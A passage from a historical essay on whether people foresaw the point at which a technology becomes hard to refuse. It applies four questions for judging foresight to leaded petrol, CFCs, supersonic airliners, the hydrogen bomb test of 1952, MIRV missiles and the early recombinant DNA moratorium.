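### What the missing false alarms would change

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the warnings that nobody remembers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 new technologies are about to become entrenched. Some signal, perhaps a rush of factory building, appears in 80 of those 100. It also appears in 180 of the other 900, or 20% of them. The chance that a technology showing the signal really is about to become entrenched is

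80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

The signal catches four closings out of five, but more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. It would still be worth having, because seeing it raises the probability of a closing from 10% to about 30%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 20 in 740, or just under 3%.

We can't tell how reliable the signal is without examining technologies that did not become entrenched, and collections of disasters leave those out. A historian who studied only the 100 technologies that became entrenched would find the signal in 80 of them and might well think it an excellent guide, whether it appeared in 5% of the other technologies or in 80%. At 5%, a warning would be right 64% of the time, but at 80% it would be right only 10% of the time, which is no better than having no signal.

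### Four questions to ask of any case

When someone claims that people saw a closing coming, four questions guard against most of these errors.

1. Did anyone make a dated statement before the closing? Minutes, letters and published articles count, but memoirs do not, for the reason that Nixon's trips illustrate. The closing needs a date as well, and historians may disagree about it. The experts who predicted that one reactor design would dominate, for example, may have done so after the US Navy's choice had largely settled the matter.

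2. Did the statement name the mechanism of closing? The writer should have identified what would make refusal expensive, such as a contract, a new industry or a rival's progress. Deane's remarks on asbestos fail here because they concern only the harm. Insisting on a mechanism also makes it harder to turn a vague expression of unease into a prophecy.

3. Did it reach someone who could act? A correct memorandum that stayed in a junior official's drawer shows that the closing was visible to that official. It does not show that the institution could have used the knowledge.

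4. Did similar warnings elsewhere prove wrong? This is the hardest to answer, since it means searching for technologies that looked just as close to entrenchment and then went nowhere. If nobody has searched, a case that passes on the other three counts shows that somebody saw the closing coming, but not that the people they warned had good reason to believe them.

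## Did anyone see it coming with leaded petrol, CFCs and supersonic airliners?

Collingridge counted lead in petrol among the effects of the motor car that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. By October 1922, before drivers could buy leaded petrol, a government chemist had foreseen the harm. Whether anyone also foresaw that refusing the fuel would become expensive is an open question.

### Leaded petrol

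In car engines of the time, some of the fuel tended to explode too early in the cylinder. This "knocking" wasted power and limited how far engineers could compress the mixture of fuel and air. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer in Charles Kettering's research laboratory at General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey later formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. The chemical company DuPont, which owned about a third of General Motors, made most of it.

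Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reconstructs from the archives what the US Public Health Service knew. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the assistant surgeon general that the lead additive was "a serious menace to the public health". He reported that several people had already suffered serious lead poisoning during early production, and he expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them refused, because they might take a year and "trial of the material under ordinary conditions" would show whether people were at risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered public health, Midgley replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental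 data. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

The director had chosen to let public use serve as the test. That can work if harm shows up quickly, while the product is still easy to withdraw. But lead builds up in the body over years, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust fumes, later said that hardly one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case of lead poisoning caused by inhalation. After two years of sales, Midgley also treated public use as a test. He told The World, a New York newspaper, that the absence of sick garage workers was "a large-scale service test" and better than any laboratory test, and added that the company had not tested what exhaust did in the streets.

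Factory workers fell ill much faster than the public. *The Ethyl Controversy* (Kovarik, 1993) describes how men at Standard Oil's new plant in Bayway, New Jersey, opened the reaction vessel by hand and scraped out steaming lead residue with shovels. DuPont engineers visited the plant in September 1924, but their warnings had no effect. In the last week of October, five of the plant's 49 workers died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned leaded petrol, and New York's ban lasted more than three years.

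Leaded petrol was still easy to refuse in 1924, and the companies' own papers are the best evidence of that. Kovarik argues that General Motors was only tentatively committed to lead that year. Irénée du Pont wrote that summer that the product might fail because of a better substitute, its toxicity or its effect on engines. A month after the Bayway deaths, Kettering saw a demonstration in Germany of another additive, iron carbonyl. He drafted an excited telegram saying that 70 cents' worth would replace a pound of tetraethyl lead, which then cost at least $1.16, but later said that iron carbonyl had disappointed him in an engine test. Petrol blended with benzene or alcohol also resisted knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, found that General Motors and Standard Oil often discussed such alternatives in private while telling the public that there were none.

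The company stopped selling leaded petrol on 5 May 1925. By then, motorists had bought about 300 million gallons in 27 months, according to Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*. Americans were using at least six billion gallons of petrol a year, so leaded petrol made up roughly 2% of the total. Motorists drove without it until sales resumed in 1926.

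Henderson predicted how this would change, in a passage that Kitman (2000) prints in full in *The Secret History of Lead*. Henderson expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that neither officials nor drivers would notice it until almost everyone was using leaded petrol. By then, he warned, many people would have bought cars "that can run only on that fuel". He was describing how these cars, a complementary asset, would make the fuel hard to give up. Rosner and Markowitz quote the same passage but cut the words about the cars, so their quotation includes the forecast that leaded petrol would spread but omits the reason it would be hard to stop.

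They also say that Henderson gave this warning at the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May 1925, but it does not appear among his remarks in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Rosner and Markowitz's notes also cite the *New York Times* of 22 April, so Henderson probably made the prediction about four weeks before the conference. On either date, he made it well before the closing, and he named a mechanism, so the prediction meets the first two of the four questions for judging whether people saw a closing coming.

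The answer to the third question, whether the warning reached someone who could act, is less encouraging. Cumming opened the conference by explaining that no federal law let the Public Health Service control the shipment of such a substance, even if it was harmful. States and cities held that power. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had full authority if petrol were a food, and asked for a law to close the gap.

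The Navy already benefited from leaded fuel. Commander Wilson told the conference that it was the only satisfactory aviation fuel the Navy had, and that protecting the supply was of great military importance. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof could justify stopping it. New York's health commissioner proposed a resolution calling for a halt to distribution until a committee had reported. Howard said the companies were inclined to agree to a halt but objected "most strenuously" to the conference demanding it. The final text only endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales as wise, which left the company free to resume them.

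The Surgeon General's committee of seven experts had until January to report on leaded petrol. Its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including drivers who had used the fuel for about two years. Howell and colleagues found "no good grounds for prohibiting" it, provided that the states regulated it. They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and wrote that wider use might prove more dangerous and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause disease. They therefore asked for the investigation to continue at public expense, so that states could change their regulations if the findings warranted it.

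This was sensible advice if the states would find it as easy to ban leaded petrol later as in 1926. Henderson had explained in public why they would not, but the conference had asked the committee about the health hazard, and nobody had asked it to assess how hard the fuel would be to withdraw. The government then failed to carry out the further studies, and the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation paid for its own studies.

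Anyone who wanted to check Henderson's prediction could have asked the carmakers whether they planned engines that would need the fuel, and might also have asked the seller how fast it expected to grow. In March 1923 Midgley had written to Kettering that they could count on at least 20% of the country's petrol sales. Kitman reports that the share reached 80% within a decade.

The fourth question is whether similar warnings elsewhere proved wrong. Another forecast that influenced the same decision was wrong. According to a 1936 DuPont legal history that Kovarik quotes, one motive for the original research was a belief that petrol would run out or become prohibitively expensive in about 25 years. General Motors expected that the high-compression engines lead made possible would then be easier to switch to alcohol, so its planners saw leaded petrol as a step towards abandoning petrol. An official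 in 1925 had two plausible forecasts about what cars would burn, and only one of them was right.

The American phase-out began in 1975. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were by then fitting to clean exhaust, so new cars needed unleaded fuel while many older ones still used leaded. Filling stations had to sell both for more than a decade while the old cars wore out. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted lead to a trace in 1986. It estimated that this would add roughly $600 million to refining costs that year, well below what it expected the country to save on health care, repairs and fuel. Europe finished its phase-out in 2000, and Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol, finished in 2021.

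Giving up leaded petrol was therefore bearable once someone decided to do it. The cars explain why that took ten years, but not why nobody tried for fifty. Kovarik attributes much of that delay to research. For about four decades the main authority on lead in the body was Robert Kehoe, a university professor who was also the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation's medical director. Kehoe taught that lead was natural in people and harmless below a threshold. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had kept finding lead contamination everywhere while trying to measure the age of the earth, published evidence against this, and then lost research funding. Henderson foresaw that cars would entrench the fuel. His prediction did not mention that control of the evidence would also entrench it, although he had complained that the company was paying for the government's own study.

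When the committee cleared leaded petrol, it suspected the fuel was harmful but could not prove it. It did not consider that the cheap chance to decline the fuel would close, although this was already in print. Nobody, including Henderson, knew when that would happen.

### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could kill people. In 1928 Kettering asked Midgley for something safer, and Midgley's team found that a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, would work without poisoning anyone or catching fire. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. In 1924 he had similarly washed his hands in tetraethyl lead for reporters, although Rosner and Markowitz note that he had recently spent a long holiday in Florida recovering from lead poisoning. The candle demonstration was fair, because CFCs were far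 safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced.

In 1930 nobody could have usefully warned of the real harm from CFCs, because it depends on reactions high in the atmosphere that chemists worked out only in the early 1970s. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and colleagues, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that the presence of these compounds posed no conceivable hazard. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained the danger in *Nature*.

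CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere over many years, and there ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then takes part in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. By 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

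CFCs were easier to give up in some uses than in others. Spray cans accounted for about half of American use. A can lasts a few months, and its maker could switch to butane and propane, which were cheaper, or to a pump. Some manufacturers had dropped CFCs by 1975, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Refrigerators were harder to change because they last fifteen years or more, and their compressors, seals and lubricating oil all have to suit the refrigerant. The known alternatives were the dangerous gases that CFCs had replaced. DuPont began looking for safer substitutes after 1974 but gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

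Someone in 1974 could have sorted these uses by exit cost without knowing any atmospheric chemistry, just by asking how long the equipment lasted and whether a substitute was on sale. This supports the view that exit cost is often easier to judge than harm. The US National Academy of Sciences changed its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, then to 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third each spring, which the models had not predicted. A government that timed its action by the latest estimate of harm would have seen the least reason to act in 1984, a year before that report.

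Two years after Farman's report, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later revisions required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

The treaty restored a chance to give up CFCs cheaply that had seemed lost, at least for refrigeration. Much of the cost of giving them up in 1980 came from the lack of substitutes, which chemical companies had little reason to develop while CFCs were legal and cheap and nobody expected a phase-out. The treaty's fixed timetable gave those companies a market for substitutes. Owners could mostly keep their old refrigerators until they wore out, so they lost little of what they had already spent.

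Other industries may be harder to move than CFC production, because a handful of firms made most of the world's CFCs and stood to profit from selling the replacements. Some of those replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to cut in 2016. Even with CFC production stopped, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

On the four questions, Molina and Rowland's article has a date and reached legislators, but it describes a mechanism of harm and does not discuss refrigerators becoming hard to replace. An engineer in 1930 could have seen that owners would depend on whatever gas their machines used, but would have had no reason to act on this, because nobody suspected the gas was harmful. Better foresight that the chance to decline was closing would not have made up for that missing knowledge.

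### Concorde and the American supersonic transport

Britain and France agreed by treaty on 29 November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner and share the cost equally. The treaty had no withdrawal clause. By most accounts British ministers wanted it left out because they feared that France would drop out and leave Britain with only its half of the aircraft.

Officials had expected Concorde's development to cost between £150 million and £170 million. By the time a Labour government took office in October 1964, the estimate had risen to about £280 million, and ministers told France that they urgently wanted to re-examine the project. France refused to stop. The government's lawyers advised that France could sue Britain in the International Court of Justice, and ministers feared damages of up to £200 million. In January 1965 Britain agreed to carry on.

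The damages were larger than the £140 million Britain expected to pay as its half of the development bill, so on the figures available the government was right to stay. But development eventually cost the two countries more than £1 billion, and Britain's half was well above £200 million even after allowing for inflation. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, all with the two countries' own national airlines.

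Concorde reverses the pattern of leaded petrol. The chance to decline it closed when ministers signed the treaty in 1962. The treaty imposed a legal obligation that anyone could read, and the ministers who could have kept the chance open were the ones who closed it. They needed no forecast to see it closing, so it hardly matters whether similar forecasts had failed. They did not know the harm, which was mostly financial. They signed away the chance to leave before finding out how much the aircraft would cost or how few airlines would want it.

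The United States started developing its own supersonic airliner in 1963 and at the end of 1966 chose Boeing to build it. Congress funded most of the work through annual votes, so opponents could try to stop it every year. They could cite a 1964 test in which the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, making more than 1,200 sonic booms. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. A White House review led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised against the project in 1969. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

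By then the government had spent more than $800 million, but Boeing had not finished a prototype, let alone a production line. Airlines had reserved places in the queue but were not obliged to buy. Two months later the House voted to revive the project. Boeing replied that restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate declined. Once Boeing had begun to dismiss its engineers, continuing to refuse the aircraft was cheaper than restarting the project.

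With supersonic airliners, people did warn that an opportunity was closing, but they were mistaken. In November 1962 Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, warned President Kennedy that if the United States did not begin its own aircraft at once, American airlines would buy foreign ones and the country would lose 50,000 jobs and billions of dollars. Supporters still argued in 1971 that cancellation would hand the market to Concorde and its Soviet rival, but no American airline bought either aircraft.

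Halaby's warning had a date and a mechanism (rivals capturing the market), and it went straight to the president. It does at least as well as Henderson's on the first three questions, but it was a false alarm. Henderson's was easier to check at the time, because carmakers knew what fuel their next engines would need. Halaby's depended on whether airlines would want an aircraft that no one had yet flown, which nobody knew in 1962.

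## Did officials recognise the last chance to stop the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles?

Najeeb Halaby expected foreign rivals to win the airliner market if America held back, but they did not. American officials heard the same kind of argument about nuclear weapons, where a mistake could do far more harm than the loss of an export market. With the hydrogen bomb, and later with missiles that aim several warheads at separate targets, some people in or near government said that a test would end the chance to stop the weapon.

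### The advice of 1949

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen, and adding fuel makes it more powerful. Its designers expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and several allies in Washington pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

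The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made America's nuclear weapons, put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, quotes the committee's report. All eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort, although they gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Russians did, because American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

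On 31 January 1950 three senior officials took seven minutes to give President Truman their recommendation on the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could build it, they nodded, and he said that in that case America had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bundy thought Truman was right to go ahead rather than renounce the bomb unilaterally, but nobody had offered him Fermi and Rabi's alternative. There is no record that anyone asked the two physicists to develop it. Oppenheimer understood their idea, but he had warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the existing American one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

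The design Teller had in mind did not work. Calculations in 1950 showed that it would need far more tritium, a rare and costly form of hydrogen, than he had estimated, and that the fuel would probably not keep burning anyway (Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*). That winter a panel under Oppenheimer judged a hydrogen bomb unlikely within five years (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*). In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported that compressing the fuel with the energy of an atomic bomb would get round both problems. The United States tested the resulting design less than twenty months later.

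Experts with access to all the classified information badly misjudged how soon the technical obstacles would be overcome. The test was much easier to foresee, because in September 1951 Los Alamos proposed a full-scale trial for November 1952, which gave officials about fourteen months' notice.

### The proposal of 1952

In the spring of 1952 the State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war, and Bundy soon became its secretary. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush raised the idea on 6 May that the United States could tell the Soviet Union it would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets gave the same assurance. This would show whether the Soviets kept their word, without inspections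 on their territory. Bush called it an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, doubted its value because the United States had always insisted that disclosure and inspection come first, and a deal without them would suggest they were unnecessary.

The idea depended on two technical facts. The 1949 committee had explained that only a full test would show whether a design worked, so a country that did not test could not be sure it had a weapon. A hydrogen bomb test would also be very hard to hide, since American aircraft had already picked up debris from the far smaller Soviet explosion of 1949. A ban on tests would therefore be almost a ban on the weapon, and each side could check the other's compliance from outside its borders.

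The same reasoning explains why the first test would end the chance. Before anyone has tested, both sides give up the same thing by agreeing to stop. After one side has succeeded, a ban leaves it with a proven design and its rival with an unproven one, so the rival has good reason to refuse. The test also gives the rival knowledge that cannot be taken back. It shows that the weapon can be built, and Bush and Oppenheimer feared that the debris might even show how.

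The device for the November test, code-named Mike, weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could have carried it. Officials did not expect usable weapons for about another 18 months. Anyone who judged the time left by counting bombs in the stockpile would have thought there was plenty, as would someone counting steam cars in 1904.

In a memorandum in early September, the panel argued that the government should postpone Mike and use the time to explore an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test. It also objected to holding the test just before a presidential election, because the next president would have to live with the consequences without having had any say. The State Department later published the memorandum in the volume covering *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*.

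Even then it was a little late for the simplest ban, which would have forbidden every explosion involving fusion. In May 1951 the United States had already set off a test called George, in which an atomic bomb ignited a small quantity of hydrogen fuel. The remaining option was to negotiate a ban on large fusion explosions, which no one had yet tried.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, separately asked for a delay, for different reasons. *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints much of the letter Bethe sent to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission on 9 September. Bethe had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but joined the work once it looked feasible. He now worried that politicians would use a successful test in the last days of the election campaign, that voters might conclude the country was invincible, and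 that Western Europeans would be alarmed. He wanted the test postponed until about 15 November, and wrote that a delay of two weeks or a month would hardly affect the weapons programme.

Bush took the arms-control argument to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. By Bundy's account, Acheson would not try to change a plan that had so much technical success and political support, and nobody put the argument to Truman. Truman did hear the suggestion that he wait until after the election, and took it as an attempt to let politics affect national security.

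Other officials were no more receptive. A small committee made up of Acheson, the defence secretary Robert Lovett and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission advised the president on such matters (Lay, 1952, *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*). At a meeting on 9 October, Lovett said that everyone should put the panel's idea out of mind and destroy any papers about it. In September, Acheson's staff on United Nations affairs had advised him to do nothing that might disturb America's favourable position in the disarmament talks. On 11 September, Oppenheimer told one of the American negotiators that the panel did not expect to finish its main report until after the new year, by which time two months would have passed since the test.

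The Atomic Energy Commission's *Approval for Operation Ivy* (1952), a memorandum on the test series that included Mike, is dated 30 October. Mike exploded two days later with a force equal to ten million tons of TNT. Dwight Eisenhower won the election on 4 November and, according to the Commission's official history, learned of the explosion from a top secret memorandum.

The panel's warning meets the tests for judging foresight better than Henderson's on leaded petrol, because it has a date, gives a mechanism and reached a man who could have acted on it. Bush's best-known statement, that Mike had ended "the only type of agreement that I thought possible with Russia", is weaker evidence because he made it in April 1954, when he knew what had followed. He was testifying at the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The minutes of May 1952 are safer evidence for the ban itself,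 but they do not record Bush saying that the test would end the chance. The evidence for that is the September memorandum.

### Would Stalin have agreed?

Anyone who knew the American test schedule could see when the United States would lose its chance to forgo the hydrogen bomb. Whether keeping that chance open would have achieved anything depended on Stalin, and nobody in Washington had a comparable way to predict what he would do.

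The panel heard opposing views on whether the Soviets would build the new weapons if the United States did not, and neither speaker had much direct evidence. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) enclosed minutes of a June meeting at which an unnamed specialist on the Soviet Union said he saw no reason to delay, since the Soviets would build the weapons in any case. A scientific guest thought an American success was bound to spur the Soviets on, and that without it they might not have gone ahead, because the hydrogen bomb was more a weapon of horror than one that could decide a war.

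Evidence that has since come out of Russia mostly supports the specialist. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who became the best-known designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, joined a group working on it in 1948. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, from going forward. He believed they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it.

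Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, but he was a physicist in his twenties and was not present for Stalin's decisions. His remark also applies better to the majority's 1949 advice that the United States renounce the hydrogen bomb unilaterally than to a mutual ban with detection. Still, if Stalin would have suspected a trick in unilateral renunciation, he would probably have suspected one in a mutual ban too.

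The proposal had another weakness that American accounts tend to overlook. Each side would have had to check the ban from outside its rival's borders, so both needed to be good at detecting tests. The United States was, but the Soviet Union may not have been. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow after the Mike test, hoping to find debris in it, and that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Wellerstein notes that a wire service reported Mike within a week, so Stalin could perhaps have relied on American newspapers, but they seem unlikely to have reassured him.

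Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets did learn from the debris, because its isotope ratios would have shown that the fuel had burned under great compression, the central secret of the new design. The first comparable Soviet test came three years after Mike, which Bethe told them was about what he would expect if the Soviets had worked this out. Their inference is plausible, and the British did learn from the debris of a later Soviet test. But Yulii Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb laboratory, later said that his side had obtained nothing useful from Mike because its methods of collecting and analysing debris were still too poor. His account agrees with the story of the snow, but Soviet scientists also had national pride at stake, so it does not quite settle the question.

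For the sake of argument, York assumed that Stalin would have acted in bad faith. He asked what would have happened if the United States had held back in 1950 and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion but could not be scaled up like the American Mike device. York assumed that this test would have set off an American crash programme, which would have started with better theory and faster computers than the real one had.

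| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have developed the hydrogen bomb at about the same time. York thought this would not have mattered much, because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes years, and the United States had more factories and far more atomic bombs. In November 1952 it had also tested a purely atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, about as powerful as the device the Soviet Union tested the following summer. York therefore thought the United States would have lost little if it had tried restraint and failed, though he put the chance of restraint leading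 to an agreement at much less than even.

I find the military part of this persuasive, but York knew in 1975 what the Soviet bomb of 1953 had been, while Truman's advisers had to allow for something worse. York's most probable case assumes that Mike helped or at least spurred the Soviets, so it is somewhat weaker if Khariton was right about the debris. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought forgoing the bomb was politically impossible, since no president could have survived the news that the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb and America had chosen not to build one. The 1952 proposal would have been easier to defend than a decision not to build the bomb, because it called for delaying the test and making Stalin an offer, with the American device ready to test if he refused.

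Neither government showed much interest in a ban after Stalin died. In *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, from the spring of 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a halt because they expected it to lead to pressure for further limits without the safeguards of a full disarmament system. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in February 1955 President Eisenhower saw nothing to gain from an agreement to stop hydrogen bomb tests, and that the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, was similarly unenthusiastic. But by then each country had set off a fusion explosion, and the Americans were well ahead. Bush's theory predicts that both would lose interest at this point, so their reluctance is weak evidence of what they would have done in 1952.

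In 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and they checked one another without inspectors, much as Fermi and Rabi had envisaged. By then all three had hydrogen bombs. Bundy complained that neither Washington nor Moscow had asked the other about such a deal in 1952. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted, but Washington could hardly have found out without asking.

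### Missiles with several warheads

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to targets far apart. After the main rocket burns out, a small guided stage changes course several times and releases one warhead on each course.

Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but could not see how many warheads were under a nose cone. Once a country had proved that a type of missile could carry three, its rivals had to assume that every missile of that type did. Flight tests were easier to monitor, because designers needed many of them before they could trust the system, and ships and radars near the landing areas could watch the warheads separate and come down. Both sides could check an agreement to stop testing before the tests had succeeded, but an agreement to remove the extra warheads afterwards would have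 needed inspectors at the silos. The SALT II treaty of 1979 applied the same logic by counting every missile of a type that had once flown with multiple warheads as carrying them.

The United States first tested its two multiple-warhead (MIRV) missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. President Johnson was about to announce arms talks with the Soviet Union, and some advocates of arms control wanted him to postpone the tests until the talks had begun. Four days after the tests, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until November 1969.

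Meanwhile, the tests continued. In June 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, introduced Senate Resolution 211, which called for both countries to suspend them. His argument, which was close to Bush's, was that a halt would be far harder to verify once the tests were complete. President Nixon said that month that he would consider a joint halt as part of an arms agreement, but not a unilateral one.

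The Senate passed a broader, nonbinding version of the resolution on 9 April 1970, by 72 votes to 6. It urged the president to propose that both countries immediately suspend further deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic nuclear weapons, subject to verification. The Air Force had already told Congress that it would start installing Minuteman III in June, so the senators had a public date for when at least part of the chance to stop multiple-warhead missiles would end. They voted about two months before that date, but nearly twenty months after the first flight test.

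Within weeks the two governments exchanged proposals at the talks in Vienna, but neither proposal led to an agreement. Each government asked for a ban that suited its own position. The Americans, who had done much of their testing, offered to ban both tests and deployment if the Soviets accepted inspectors on their territory, which the Soviets had always refused. The Soviets, who had not yet tested a true MIRV, offered to ban production and deployment but wanted tests to remain legal. That would have let them catch up, and the Americans would have had no means of checking whether they kept to the ban.

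Bush's reasoning would lead us to expect this once one side has pulled ahead. It doesn't show that the Soviets would have accepted a test ban in the summer of 1968, when neither side had flown a MIRV. The Soviets were already developing larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and that August they began testing one with three warheads that fell in a fixed pattern. American officials argued about whether this counted as a MIRV. A ban on separately aimed warheads would have needed some way to distinguish them from warheads that fell in a fixed pattern, and the Pentagon would have been reluctant to give the Soviets the benefit of the doubt.

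The Air Force installed its first Minuteman IIIs in June 1970, each with three warheads, and Poseidon went to sea in March 1971. The main public reason for MIRVs had been to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited those defences to a token number of interceptors, which largely removed that reason. But neither the treaty nor the agreement on offensive missiles signed with it restricted MIRVs, and the programme continued.

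In August 1973 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that the Soviet Union had tested MIRVs. The Soviets were deploying them by 1975, and their largest missile could carry up to ten. American planners soon worried that a fraction of the Soviet force could destroy American missiles in their silos, a danger that the American lead in MIRVs had helped to create. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in a background briefing on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970".

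In this remark, Kissinger admitted that he had not thought hard enough about the weapon. People often quote it as a confession that he let a real chance go, but he could regret not thinking harder without believing the Soviets would have agreed to stop. Brooke had pressed the warning on Nixon directly. In 1993 Russia and the United States signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from all their land-based missiles. It never took effect, but the United States took the extra warheads off its own land-based missiles anyway and finished in 2014, 44 years after it had installed the first.

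A weapon's first test does not always start an arms race. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed a satellite. Opponents had warned for several years that such a test would ruin the prospects for a ban on anti-satellite weapons and start a competition with the Soviet Union. No ban followed, as they had predicted. But Congress stopped further tests against objects in space within months, the Air Force cancelled the weapon in 1988, and the competition did not come. The Soviet Union had tested a cruder system for years and had announced a moratorium in 1983. The opponents had the technical argument about verification right, but they could infer very little from it about what Congress or the Soviet government would do.

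## What did institutions go by when they refused early?

The American arguments for stopping the hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile each centered on an upcoming test, and both tests went ahead. Some refusals did come in time, and few of those in Maas's catalogue are as well documented as the one molecular biologists agreed on among themselves in 1974.

### The DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different sources. He was going to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a student in his laboratory, planned to grow the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape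 and spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the group had wanted to wait until it could be sure there was no risk.

By refusing alone, Berg's laboratory lost its lead and did not stop anyone else. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA, which made it easy to join pieces from almost any two sources. Mertz used the method to join the virus's DNA to bacterial DNA, then destroyed the product without putting it into bacteria. The following spring Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA carrying antibiotic resistance, and showed that the result would multiply inside *E. coli*. They later received the patents.

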